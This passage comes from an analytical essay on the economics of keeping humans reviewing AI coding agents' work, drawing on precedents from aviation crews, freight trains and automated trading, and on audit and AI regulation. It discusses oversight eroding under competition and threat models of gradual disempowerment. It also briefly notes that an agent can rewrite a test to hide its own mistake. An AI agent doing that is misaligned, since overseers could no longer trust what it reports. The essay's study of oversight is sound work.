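- *L* be the loss the company itself would bear if the defect reached customers

Review then prevents an average loss of *p* × *d* × *L* per change. A company that considers only its own money reviews a change when

*p* × *d* × *L* > reviewer's pay + cost of delay

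Suppose a 15-minute review costs $30 in pay and $10 in delay, the reviewer catches 30% of the remaining serious defects, and each such defect costs the company $20,000. If 1% of changes have a serious defect, review prevents an average loss of $60 per change, which is more than its $40 cost. If the agents improve and the rate falls to 0.5%, review prevents an average loss of only $30, and the company stops reviewing changes.

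A company can also apply the rule to one change at a time. At a defect rate of 0.5%, review is worth its cost if a defect in the change could cost the company more than about $27,000. The fix to the shop's monthly export is probably below that threshold, and a change to payment code is probably well above it. Teams that send only risky changes to a human reviewer are roughly following this rule.

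The reviewer's skill matters as much as the agent's. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that overseeing automated work erodes the skills it requires. If *d* fell from 30% to 15%, the gain at a 1% defect rate would also drop to $30. The company would then stop reviewing even though its agents had not improved.

### Losses that fall on other people

Now suppose each defect costs $60,000 in total, of which the company bears $20,000 and its customers and others bear the rest.

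| Chance of a serious defect | Gain to the company | Gain to everyone | Cost of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $60 | $180 | $40 |
| 0.5% | $30 | $90 | $40 |
| 0.2% | $12 | $36 | $40 |

At 1%, review is worth its cost to both the company and society. At 0.2%, it costs more than it saves either of them, so the company is right to stop. The problem arises between about 0.67% and 0.22%, where review no longer pays for the company but is still worthwhile for society.

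If the company bore the whole $60,000 loss, it would keep reviewing until the defect rate fell to 0.22%. However fast agents improved, review would end only when nobody had a good reason to pay for it. A falling defect rate is therefore good in itself, and oversight ends too early because the company bears only part of the loss.

This gap can be very large for rare disasters, because a company can't lose more than it is worth. Suppose one change in 100,000 has a defect that would do $500 million of damage, and the company is worth $5 million. A check by the same reviewer is then worth $1,500 per change to society but at most $15 to the company.

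The cost of delay can widen the gap further. If a customer leaves for a rival because a feature came late, the rival gains the sale that the company loses. Society loses much less than the company does, so the company has too strong a reason to hurry.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) includes the same gap in a model of the whole economy. Each company that uses agents bears some fraction of the harm they cause (one third in the example above). As that fraction approaches zero, spending on verification falls to the minimum. In the model, a company also spends more on verification as it runs more agents, because it has more to lose, and less as the agents get better at doing what people intend.

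Two other papers find similar gaps. *Cognitive Debt* (2026) treats a population's ability to check AI output as a public good. People who let AI do their thinking consider the future value of the skill they lose, but not the harm to others who relied on them to spot mistakes. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), investors allow for losses from misbehaving agents when they price AI capacity. But each investor treats the probability of those losses as fixed, and some of the harm falls on other firms. Shareholders are therefore unlikely to close the gap by themselves.

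### When agents work faster than reviewers

The review rule compares a reviewed change with an unreviewed one. A company whose agents produce changes faster than its reviewers can read them also has to decide whether to release the unread changes or hold them back.

Suppose each change earns the company $500 before any losses from defects, and the defect rate is 1%. An unreviewed change then earns $300 on average, and a reviewed one earns $320 after the cost of review. If the agents produce 40 changes an hour and one reviewer can read four, the company has these options:

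| Policy | Changes released per hour | Earnings per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Release only reviewed changes | 4 | $1,280 |
| Review four, release the rest unread | 40 | $12,080 |
| Hire nine more reviewers | 40 | $12,800 |

Hiring more reviewers is the best option, but skilled reviewers take time to find. Until they arrive, holding back the unread changes costs the company $10,800 an hour, so it can release 90% of its code unread even if it accepts that review is worth the money.

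Customers and others would often prefer it to wait. If each defect causes a total loss of $60,000 and the $500 measures what a change is worth to society, an unread change does $100 more harm than good on average, while a reviewed one does $40 more good than harm.

A rival that releases everything can also add features ten times as fast. The careful company could charge more for safer software, but only if customers could recognise it. Customers see the features and the price immediately, while defects may take months to appear. Catalini and colleagues expect this to produce a "lemons market", a term economists took from used cars. Buyers who can't tell a sound product from a bad one will pay only for average quality, so sellers who spend extra on quality lose money and leave the market.

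### A game between two firms

Competition can remove a reviewer even when a firm on its own would keep one. Suppose two software firms each earn $10 million a year while both review their agents' code. Dropping review has four effects:

- The firm saves $1 million in review costs.
- It takes $3 million of business from its rival if the rival still reviews.
- It loses $2 million from its own defects.
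- Its rival also loses $2 million, because customers come to trust this kind of software less.

If both drop review, neither takes business from the other. The table gives each firm's profit in millions, with firm A's first.

| | B keeps review | B drops review |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps review | 10, 10 | 5, 12 |
| A drops review | 12, 5 | 7, 7 |

A earns $2 million more by dropping review whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both drop it and earn $7 million, less than the $10 million they earned before. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Without a rival, A would have kept its reviewers, because dropping them would save $1 million but cost $2 million.

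In general, let *S* be the saving from dropping review, *M* the business at stake, *F* the firm's loss from its own defects and *E* the loss it causes its rival. Each firm drops review when *S* + *M* > *F*. If both drop it, both are worse off when *F* + *E* > *S*. If only the first condition holds, both firms profit from dropping review, and any harm falls on their customers. Neither firm would then want to restore review, so an agreement between them would not help those customers.

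Reputation or large private losses can prevent the dilemma by raising *F*. If customers can trace defects to the firm that released them, or a court makes that firm pay, its own loss might be $5 million instead of $2 million. A firm that drops review alone then earns $9 million, less than the $10 million it earns when both firms keep review. If its rival has already dropped review, a firm earns $5 million by keeping it and $4 million by dropping it. Both firms therefore keep their reviewers.

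Reputation protects review less well once review has become rare, because a customer angry about a defect has nowhere better to go if every supplier has stopped reviewing. Suppose a firm's own loss is $5 million while its rival reviews but only $3 million once the rival has stopped. Each firm then keeps review if its rival does and drops it otherwise. An industry can stay with or without review for a long time, and if a few large firms abandon it, the rest might follow.

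In that case an agreement to keep review would largely enforce itself, because no firm gains by breaking it alone. In the prisoner's dilemma, each firm does gain by breaking it, so someone has to check that firms comply. Firms that deal with each other for years can sometimes keep the agreement without an outside checker, because each threatens to drop review if the other does. With the profits in the table, this threat works if each firm values next year's profit at least 40% as much as this year's. But each firm must be able to see whether the other is still reviewing, and from outside, a firm whose reviewers approve everything looks much like one whose reviewers check the code.

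The number of firms matters too. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models firms that replace workers, which leaves people with less to spend on every firm's products. Suppose automating a task saves a firm $1 but destroys $3 of demand, spread equally over all firms. With two firms, each bears $1.50 of the loss it causes, so neither automates. With four, each bears only 75 cents, so all of them automate and end up $2 worse off per task. Lost trust in software could work the same way, since a firm with half the market has much more reason to protect its industry's reputation than a firm with 1%.

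### Why human checking might gain value

Several economists expect people who check AI work to become more valuable, because cheap output increases demand for whatever still limits production. Coey (2026) gives the simplest version. Production needs tasks that AI can do (*A*) and tasks that it can't (*B*), and output is the smaller of the two:

*Y* = min(*A*, *B*)

Once agents can write almost unlimited code, writing more of it adds nothing. In Coey's example, someone divides their time equally between programming and communication. Halving communication time raises their output by a third. If AI has already cut programming time to zero, halving communication time doubles their output.

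Coey also gives the best objection to this argument, which is that the doubling measures both the bottleneck's importance and the reward for removing it, so companies will work hardest to automate whatever people still do. Bottlenecks can last. The economists Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines have taken over about 2% of tasks a year since 1950 (summarised in Balsinde, 2026). But coding agents are improving far faster than that rate suggests.

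*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models work in which the quality of the result is the product of the quality of each task, so one badly done task can ruin the whole. The name comes from the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Workers in the model have a fixed amount of time, so when a machine takes over one task, they can spend longer on the rest and do them better.

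Suppose an engineer divides the day equally between writing and reviewing code, and the quality of each task equals the share of the day spent on it. The result has a quality of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If an agent writes code with a quality of 0.9 and the engineer reviews all day, the quality of the result rises to 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Careless review also does more harm than before, because a fall of 0.1 in review quality now lowers the quality of the result by 0.09 instead of 0.05.

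This can raise the engineer's pay, but only while no machine can review nearly as well. An AI reviewer with a quality of 0.95 would give a result of 0.855, and the company would have to decide whether the extra 0.045 from the engineer is worth a salary. Gans accepts in *The Last Ten Per Cent* that the effect on wages becomes hard to predict once full automation is credible.

The model also assumes that people use the time they save to do the remaining work better. The repository evidence suggests that many reviewers instead have more code to read.

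Catalini and colleagues make the most detailed case for verification. They compare the cost of automating a task, which falls as computing power grows, with the cost of having a person verify the result:

cost to verify = wage × time until mistakes show / experience

A compiler reveals some mistakes in milliseconds, while a bad business strategy may take years to fail. Someone is responsible for the outcome all that time, so verification can be expensive even if reading the work takes only an hour. Companies can automate a task safely when the costs of automating and verifying it are both low enough. The danger is greatest when a task is cheap to automate but too expensive to verify.

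As such tasks multiply, Catalini and colleagues expect the largest rewards to go to people and companies that can check agents' work and insure the results. But in their model, experts review the work where failure is costly to the company, as in healthcare, finance and defence, and elsewhere companies check a sample of the work or none of it.

In the model, people's long-run level of experience is proportional to the time they spend doing the work themselves or practising. If agents halve that time and nobody practises more to compensate, experience halves and the cost of verification doubles. In the earlier example, the reviewer's pay per change would rise from $30 to $60. Review would then cost $70 in total and prevent a $60 loss, so the company would stop reviewing at a defect rate of 1%.

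The main weakness of this argument is its assumption that people remain the only dependable checkers. Catalini and colleagues assume that AI reviewers share so many blind spots with the agents that relying on them greatly speeds up the loss of alignment, but they do not estimate the size of this effect. Experiments on code review have found shared mistakes, but also that a strong AI reviewer catches many faults. Scarcity also favours machines, because when good human reviewers become rare, their pay rises and fewer changes are worth sending to them.

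A company may also keep its reviewers but use them at fewer points. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models jobs in which AI does several steps in a row and a person checks only the last. Suppose a job has five steps, each check costs $10, and the AI redoes failed work for free. If the AI gets each step right 60% of the time, checking every step costs about $83 on average, and checking only the end costs $129 because the AI so rarely gets all five right. At 90%, checking every step costs $56, and checking only the end costs $17.

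If these are the company's only two options, it switches at about 67%, and four of the five checkpoints disappear at once. Oversight could therefore change little for years and then shrink suddenly after a small improvement in the agents. Demirer and colleagues find that the steps people give to AI tend to be next to each other, as the model predicts, though they used a language model to put each job's steps in order.

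The calculation assumes that the last check reveals any earlier failure. In software it often doesn't, because a change can pass after an agent rewrites a test to hide its own mistake. A company that counts only visible failures would remove the intermediate checks too soon.

### Why competition might remove it anyway

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI. Each of *n* teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus *s*. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Enmity, *e*, measures how much a team minds losing. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with *e* = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

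If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, they all settle on

*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*)

or on full safety if this comes to more than 1. No team can then do better by changing its own safety level alone. With *μ* = 1, the risk of disaster is:

| Teams | Enmity | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% |

With two teams and full enmity, the risk rises to 67% if each team knows its own capability or everyone's, because a team that knows it is weak or closely matched has more reason to take risks. This result doesn't count against telling customers who reviews their software, because the teams in the model learn who is ahead, not who is being careful.

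The model applies best when one winner takes everything. Most software companies can release a product a month late and still sell it, so they have less reason to take risks to finish first. Another objection, from a commenter in the forum discussion *AI arms race*, is that developers need some safety for their systems to work at all. A company that releases broken code has to stop and repair it, which also takes time. This gives companies a reason to keep checks that improve the product, but much less reason to keep an independent check for rare backdoors, which slows them down every day and almost never finds anything.

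Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that oversight can disappear even if nobody is in a race. Natural selection requires only variation, later versions that resemble earlier ones, and versions that spread at different rates. AI systems and the companies that use them meet all three conditions. Hendrycks expects people to check AI output carefully at first and then, after months or years without a correction, to remove oversight "in the name of efficiency". Companies that resist removing it lose ground to their competitors.

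How fast firms without review take over the market depends on the difference in growth rates. Suppose firms without review grow 20% a year, firms with review grow 10%, and one firm in ten starts without it. If no firm changes its policy, those without review would need about 50 years to reach nine tenths of the market. Imitation could make this much faster, since a manager can copy a rival's policy in a week.

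Selection can also favour firms that keep human review. If defects destroy more than about 8% of the firms without review each year, the firms with review grow faster as a group. Competition favours whatever brings a firm more profit and fewer losses that could destroy it, which includes review when the firm bears enough of the damage from defects. Hendrycks also concedes that unprecedented economic and global coordination could thwart selection, and he discusses regulation as one way to counter it.

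Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, doubt that such coordination would last. They expect firms with strict human oversight to fall well behind firms that hand control to AI, possibly until they can no longer compete. They argue more broadly that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people's work, so people lose influence over both as AI replaces that work. Companies that profit from replacing people can also use their wealth to weaken the rules that would stop them.

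This means that pressure can change *L* in the review rule. A law can make a company pay for the harm it causes, but the companies that save most by dropping review have the most to gain from changing that law. Catalini and colleagues describe a similar pressure between countries. A government that cares more about staying ahead of a rival than about safety has a reason to keep the rules loose.

Kulveit and colleagues expect firms with oversight to be at a disadvantage but do not measure it, and it may be small where reviewers read only risky changes. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such gradual scenarios assume AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose influence. If weaker oversight caused accidents, the damage could slow that progress and lead voters or customers to demand human checks again, but only if people noticed the harm and could trace it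 to its cause.

### Numbers that would decide between them

The two cases are more compatible than they look. Human checking can become more valuable to society while companies buy less of it, which is roughly what Catalini and colleagues predict. Which effect wins in a given industry depends on quantities that researchers could measure:

| Quantity | Review is more likely to last if | A way to measure it |
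|---|---|---|
| Defects people catch after automated checks (*d*) | It stays well above zero | Plant faults that the automated checks miss |
| Share of the loss the company bears | It is close to the whole loss | Compare the company's costs after incidents with everyone else's |
| Business lost by waiting for review | It is small | Compare sales, not merged changes, under different review policies |
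| Extra price for reviewed software | It covers the cost of review | Offer customers the same product with and without verified review |
| Review time per change | It rises as agents write more of the code | Log how long reviewers spend reading |

Anthropic's test of permission prompts comes closest to measuring *d*. The human testers refused only about 5% of the dangerous commands that auto mode missed. If code reviewers caught defects at the same rate, the review in the first example would prevent a loss of $10 instead of $60, and a defect would have to cost the company $80,000 to justify the review. Developers reading changes to their own products may do much better.

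The third row has only indirect evidence. Companies merge more changes when they use auto mode, but nobody has shown how many extra customers those changes bring. If they bring very few, firms could keep reviewing without losing many customers, and much of the argument from competition would fail.

The share of the loss that a company bears probably matters most, because it determines whether the company stops review at the right time or too early. This share varies widely. A bank that loses its own money through a faulty change bears most of the damage, while a small company that leaks other people's medical records may bear very little. Insurance premiums could provide an estimate if insurers charged less for software that people had reviewed, though a premium covers only the harm the company would otherwise have to pay for.

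## Other industries in which automation made a crew member optional

Airlines, railroads and trading firms have all used machines that seemed to make a human supervisor unnecessary, and all had a financial reason to remove the supervisor. Airlines went from three people in the cockpit to two, but regulators have so far required them to keep the second pilot. American freight railroads went from about five people on a train to two, and a federal rule now restricts one-person crews. In electronic trading, orders became too fast for people to check, and a regulator required firms to apply controls to orders before they reached the market.

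### From three people in the cockpit to two

Two pilots now do the work that took five people in the jet airliners of the 1950s, according to *Crewing Configuration for Single Pilot Operations*. The flight engineer, who monitored the engines and fuel, was the last of the other crew members to be removed. McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf (1981) trace the American dispute over this job in *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement*. From 1948, aircraft certified to take off at more than 80,000 pounds had to carry a flight engineer. In 1965 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) replaced this rule with a workload test that required manufacturers to show that their proposed crew could fly the aircraft safely.

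The Boeing 737 was certified in 1967 to fly with two people in the cockpit instead of three, which would save an airline one salary on every flight. The pilots' union, ALPA, wanted three. In 1970 arbitrators required United Air Lines to fly its 737s with three-person crews, and three other airlines followed. Frontier's pilots accepted two-person crews in 1976, and Wien's did in 1979 after a strike. The union had delayed the change at those airlines by roughly a decade.

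The dispute resumed in August 1980, when the FAA certified a new jet, the DC-9-80, for two pilots. The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)* reports that President Reagan's task force came after an agreement that averted a pilots' walkout. Its three members came from the satellite company COMSAT, NASA and the Air Force, and they had 120 days to do their work.

The DC-9-80 had two computers, each able to run the whole flight guidance system, and could control engine power automatically in every phase of flight. The FAA judged that ten of the design changes reduced the pilots' workload, nine of them by removing a task. But the manufacturer measured workload by counting visible tasks along a timeline, and it conceded that this left out mental work. The same method would be almost useless for code review, which is nearly all mental work.

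McLucas and colleagues also compared accident rates, using 230 accidents to American passenger jets between 1971 and 1980.

| Accidents | Two-person crews | Three-person crews |
|---|---|---|
| All, per million departures | 2.86 | 6.28 |
| Crew-related, per million departures | 1.46 | 1.73 |
| All, per million flight hours | 3.09 | 3.47 |
| Crew-related, per million flight hours | 1.58 | 0.96 |

Two-person crews look better in the first three rows and worse in the fourth. The rates imply that flights with three-person crews lasted about twice as long on average, so counting by the hour favours three-person crews. Only the difference in the first row was statistically significant, and it came mostly from turbulence injuries on the Boeing 747. None of the official accident investigations considered whether crew size had played a part.

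Other records gave the union some support. In reports of near collisions that three-person crews had noticed in time, the third person saw the other aircraft first in 37% of cases. That is about the share expected if all three were equally good lookouts, and it doesn't show that the other two would have missed the aircraft. Two-person crews also seemed to report straying from their assigned altitude more often, but reporting was voluntary and the researchers often had to infer the crew's size.

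The task force concluded that two- and three-person crews had statistically indistinguishable records and that a third person "would not be justified in the interest of safety". It could draw on more than 19 million departures by two-person jets. It also wanted other protections, including faster work on collision-avoidance systems and fewer distractions for the crew.

The later record is consistent with its conclusion. In ALPA's *A Gamble with Safety* (2024), the union's president says that the past 15-plus years have been the safest period in US aviation history, and credits the presence of at least two pilots. This record can't show how much safety a third crew member would have added, because training, aircraft and air traffic control changed too. But removing the flight engineer did not prevent a very good safety record.

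### Europe's study of flying with one pilot

Two pilots is the legal minimum for large airliners, as *Single-pilot airline operations* explains. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has studied two ways to leave just one at the controls. In extended minimum-crew operations, one pilot would fly alone during the quieter parts of a flight while the other rested, which could let airlines carry fewer relief pilots on long routes. In single-pilot operations, there would be only one pilot for the whole flight.

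EASA paid outside organisations to do the research. *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) describes simulator experiments on the first arrangement, which examined workload, situational awareness and decision-making in normal flight and when equipment failed. The project concluded that with current cockpits an equivalent level of safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated", as quoted in AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single-Pilot Operations Research* (2025). According to AFM's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025), the main problems were that a lone pilot could fall ill, tire or doze off, and that nobody would be there to cross-check the pilot's actions.

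This finding applies to present cockpits, and the question remains open. *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* (Goytia, 2025) reports that EASA had already moved its decision on reduced crews from 2027 to 2030. Pilots' unions strongly opposed reduced crews, but AFM expects Airbus to continue its research (*European Regulator Halts Single-Pilot Certification Efforts Amid Safety and Technology Concerns*, 2025). Airlines have not made the change, so there is no safety record to compare.

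### One person or two on a freight train

Train crews in the United States shrank from around five people in the 1960s to two in the 1990s, according to *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration* (11th Cir. 2026), an appeals court ruling on the current crew rule. The two are an engineer, who drives, and a conductor, who manages the cars, talks to dispatchers and handles mechanical problems.

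Positive Train Control, a newer technology, is designed to prevent collisions between trains, derailments from excessive speed and some other accidents. It makes a second crew member look less necessary, though the Federal Railroad Administration listed eight safety functions that a conductor performs and the system does not. Removing the conductor would save railroads a large sum. *Railroads Ask 11th Circ. To Void New Train Crew Size Rule* (Chiem, 2024) reports that railroads told the Eleventh Circuit in 2024 that labour costs would surge under a two-person rule.

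Two accidents brought train crew size to regulators' attention. In July 2013 an oil train with a one-person crew derailed in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, and the explosions and fires killed 47 people. Soon afterwards, an oil train in North Dakota hit a derailed grain train, and a larger crew helped to keep the fire from spreading. Comparing the two can't show how either accident would have gone with a different crew size.

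The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) proposed a two-person rule in 2016 and withdrew it in 2019, saying that its accident data did not establish that one-person crews were less safe. An appeals court threw out the withdrawal in 2021, partly because the agency had not addressed the safety concerns that most commenters raised. The agency then made a new proposal and received about 13,500 comments, more than 98.5% of them in favour of a rule. The FRA's *Train Crew Size Safety Requirements* (2024) made two people the general minimum.

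The rule leaves several ways to run a train with one person. Small and mid-sized railroads can keep most of their existing one-person operations, and can start new ones that carry no hazardous materials, if they notify the FRA and adopt certain safety measures. The largest railroads, and any railroad that wants to start carrying hazardous materials with a one-person crew, must submit a risk assessment and convince the FRA that one person would be at least as safe as two. If the FRA approves, they must send it safety data every year.

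The accident data were as inconclusive as those for cockpits. The agency's accident form recorded how many crew members were on a train, but not how many were in the controlling cab. Accidents caused by human error became over 40% more frequent between 2013 and 2022, but most trains had at least two people aboard throughout that period, so the increase is weak evidence about one-person crews. Major accidents are also too rare for a quick comparison. If one-person crews had twice as many major accidents as two-person crews over the same number of trips, the usual statistical test would need about 70 major accidents to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

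Much of the agency's case therefore came from research on the mental demands of the job and from railway workers' accounts. In one account, a conductor ran out onto the nose of the locomotive to warn a child who had not reacted to the horn or bell. Others described conductors opening a blocked crossing for an ambulance or catching an engineer's mistake. These accounts show what a second person can do, but not how often having one makes a difference.

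On 11 August 2026 the Eleventh Circuit upheld the rule by two votes to one, holding that the agency did not have to wait for crashes before acting. The National Taxpayers Union's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Full Crew Railroad Regulation* reports that the dissenting judge faulted the agency for not explaining its change of position and for leaving the extra labour costs out of its cost-benefit analysis. The group, which had filed a brief against the rule, expected the railroads to ask the full court to hear the case, and then the Supreme Court. The rule took effect in June 2024, too recently for accident figures to show whether it has made trains safer.

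### Trading faster than people can check

On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital's router, a program that passes customers' orders to the markets, began sending unwanted orders. The fault stemmed partly from a change in 2005, when someone at the firm moved a section of the router's code, according to Finextra's *Knight Capital reaches $12m SEC settlement over IT meltdown*. After Knight installed new code in 2012, the router could not detect when it had filled an order and kept sending more.

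CLMR's *SEC charges Knight Capital with violations of market access rule* reports that Knight Capital's router sent over 4 million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212. That is about 1,500 a second. A person spending ten seconds on each order would have needed more than five years of full-time work to check them all. No trading firm could have employed enough people to check every order and still competed on speed.

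People had a chance to prevent the loss. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that identified an error, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Once trading began, technology staff searched for the fault while the orders kept going out. Knight also had a tool for monitoring risk, but it could not stop the orders because it was not connected to the system that sent them, according to Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*.

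By the time the router stopped, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and sold short another $3.15 billion, according to the SEC order quoted by Courthouse News. It lost more than $460 million. If those positions had built up at a steady rate, an automatic limit of $100 million would have stopped the router after about 40 seconds.

The SEC had already adopted a rule requiring such limits in 2010, and it took effect in 2011, according to a lawyers' summary on Mondaq. Brokers with direct access to a market must have controls that address mistaken or duplicate orders, and orders that would take the firm past a set amount of credit or capital. At the speed Knight traded, only a program could apply these controls. People still choose the limits and are responsible for them, but they no longer judge each order.

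The SEC fined Knight $12 million, its first penalty under the rule. The fine was less than 3% of the trading loss, which nearly bankrupted the firm, so the loss gave other firms a much stronger reason to install limits. The case shows that a firm can neglect a compulsory machine check as well as a human one. It doesn't show how well the rule has worked since, because the news doesn't report the orders that limits block.

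### Why the second person stayed

Accident data settled neither dispute over crews, so the outcome depended largely on who had to prove their case. In 1981, similar safety records were enough to reject a third person in the cockpit. In 2019 the FRA declined to require a second person on trains because nobody had shown that one-person crews were less safe. Five years later it put the burden on the largest railroads to show that one-person crews were as safe, and two-person crews became the norm. EASA's study applied the same standard to pilots. Companies that use coding agents seldom require such proof from those who want to remove human review. Someone who wants to keep it probably has to show what it catches, and few companies count the faults it misses.

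The number of people left also mattered. After airlines removed the flight engineer, the two pilots could still catch each other's mistakes, but a single pilot would have nobody on board to do so. The equivalent in coding is releasing a change that no person has read, or that only its author has read.

| | Cockpits | Freight trains | Trading | Coding agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could people see the harm and trace it? | Yes, but not to crew size | Yes, but rarely to crew size | Yes, to one firm's router | Outages often, hidden faults much less |
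| Could one rule cover competitors? | Yes | Yes for railroads, but not for trucks | Yes, for brokers with market access | Only in part |
| Did an organised group resist? | Pilots' unions | A rail union | No comparable group | Little so far |
| Did a person have time to act? | Usually | Often | Not order by order | Before a release, but not always before a command |
| Result | Third person left, second stayed | Second stayed, with exceptions | Machine limits | Undecided |

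These three cases were hand-picked, so they illustrate conditions under which a human stayed or was removed, but they can't show how often each happens. The selection probably makes human supervisors seem more likely to stay than they are, because disputes that reach a presidential task force or a court leave long records, while companies that removed a supervisor without a dispute left much less to study.

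Some harm from software, such as an outage, is obvious, but a backdoor can go undetected for years. Even after tracing a failure to a piece of code, a company still needs to know whether a reviewer would have stopped it. The crew cases suggest that companies could, at little expense, record for every serious incident whether a person had read the change and for how long, much as the railroad form could have recorded who was in the cab. Without such records, they may be no better able to judge human review in ten years than they are now.

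Setting one rule for everybody is harder in software. A regulator must certify an airliner's design before it can enter service. Some laws apply to software, but most of it reaches customers without anyone's permission. An inspector can also count the people in a cockpit or on a train, but can't tell from a recorded approval whether anyone read the code.

A rule that covers only some competitors may send business to the others. Opponents of the train rule argued that its cost would move freight onto trucks, which could be less safe. In *Train Crew Size Safety Requirements (New Technology and Automated Operations)*, the Federal Railroad Administration replied that the costs were lower than opponents had projected and that it expected no such shift. The objection is stronger for coding, because software customers can often change suppliers more easily than a factory can change how it ships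 its goods.

Pilots could threaten to stop flying, and the rail union SMART-TD joined the court case to defend the crew rule. Programmers seldom have unions, and many of them want fewer approvals themselves, so coding lacks a source of delay that gave regulators in those industries time to gather evidence. But a job isn't necessary just because a union defends it, and ALPA, the pilots' union, was probably wrong about the need for a third cockpit crew member. McLucas and colleagues thought it was as wrong to assume that the union cared only about jobs as to assume that the manufacturers cared only about profit.

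Coding sometimes leaves a person time to act, as crew work does, and sometimes doesn't, as in trading. A finished change can wait a day for a reviewer if the company accepts the delay, but an agent running commands on a live system may do damage before anyone notices. Firms can copy the trading rule by limiting how much an agent may spend, how many records it may delete and which systems it may reach. Trading limits work well because a firm can state them in dollars, but no such number distinguishes a correct monthly export from one that omits the last day's orders. Limits can therefore contain an agent's mistakes but can't show whether its code does what the customer needs.

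## Laws, audit rules and agreements that keep a human in place

Most software companies can stop reviewing code without asking anyone, whereas an airline needs a regulator's permission to fly with fewer pilots. The main exceptions come from rules for particular uses of software. These rules were mostly written with human programmers in mind, so it is often unclear whether a program may do the review.

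| Rule | Whom it binds | Does it cover agents' code? | Would an AI reviewer be enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Makers of high-risk AI systems | Rarely | No |
| Payment-card standard | Companies that handle card data | Yes | For the review, but not for the approval |
| US rules on company accounts | Companies listed in the US | If it affects the accounts | Possibly, if the auditor accepts it |
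| Aviation software standard | Makers of aircraft software | Yes | Only if the maker proves the tool reliable |

### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk to design them so that "natural persons" can oversee them effectively while they are in use (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 14*). A natural person is a human being, so an AI reviewer would not count.

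Article 26 requires companies that use such a system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These requirements are close to the conditions for meaningful oversight, but they don't include time.

These duties have not started. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education, credit assessment and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. For AI built into products such as medical devices and machinery, they now start on 2 August 2028.

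Most coding agents will fall outside Article 14 even then, because writing software is not on the list of high-risk uses. Suppose a bank has an agent build an AI system that scores loan applicants. The scoring system is high-risk, so a person must be able to oversee it in use, but Article 14 doesn't require anyone to read the code the agent wrote. An AI tool that rated the bank's programmers would probably be high-risk too, because employment is on the list. According to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, the European Commission has issued draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. The guidelines may help with borderline cases, such as an agent that can change a power grid's control software.

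### Payment cards, company accounts and aircraft

The payment-card standard, PCI DSS, covers far more agent-written code. It comes from the PCI Security Standards Council, which the card companies founded, and binds businesses through their contracts with banks and card networks. A business that handles card data must review its custom software for vulnerabilities before release. The review may use "either manual or automated processes, or a combination of both", according to WithPCI, an unofficial copy of the standard.

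WithPCI's *6.2.3.1 If manual code reviews are performed for bespoke and custom software* sets out stricter conditions for businesses that choose manual review. The reviewers must be "individuals other than the originating code author" who know secure coding, and management must approve the change before release. An online shop could avoid these duties by having a program review its agents' changes to the checkout page, so the rule slightly discourages human review.

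The human role is firmer in approving changes. A separate requirement calls for documented approval by authorised parties before any change to a live system. PCI SSC's *AI Principles* treats AI as unsuitable for tasks that require someone to formally accept responsibility, such as management approvals. A manager may therefore have to approve a change that only programs have read. PCI SSC's *Integrating Artificial Intelligence in PCI Assessments Guidelines* (2025) similarly allows the assessors who check businesses' compliance to use AI, but leaves the final decision to a person.

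Accountants have a much older principle, separation of duties, under which the person who writes a cheque should not also approve it. The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires listed companies to report every year on the "effectiveness of the internal control structure and procedures" behind their accounts, and the larger ones also need an outside auditor's opinion. The Act doesn't mention code review, but anyone who could secretly alter the accounting software could also alter the accounts, so auditors typically sample changes and check that somebody other than the author approved each one. If the shop were listed and its accounts relied on the monthly export, the agent's fix could be in the sample.

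Agents make it less clear who wrote a change. If an engineer starts an agent and then approves its change, an auditor who regards the agent as a tool would conclude that the engineer both wrote and approved the change, while one who regards the agent as the author would conclude that the engineer only approved it. Agarwal and colleagues found that in public repositories this engineer is often the only person who examines the change. An AI reviewer could separate writing from approval, provided the engineer can't alter its instructions or overrule it. The rules leave room for this because they require a company's controls to work but don't prescribe which controls to use. But an auditor who checks approvals learns only that somebody approved the change, not whether they read the code.

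Aviation has the strictest rules. Regulators in the US and Europe accept the standard DO-178C (2011) as a way to show that aircraft software is safe. It grades software by the worst effect a failure could have. If a failure could cause a crash, the maker must meet 71 objectives, and for 30 of them "a person(s) other than the developer of the item being verified" must do the checking. If the effects would be minor, the maker must meet 26 objectives, and only two need this independent check.

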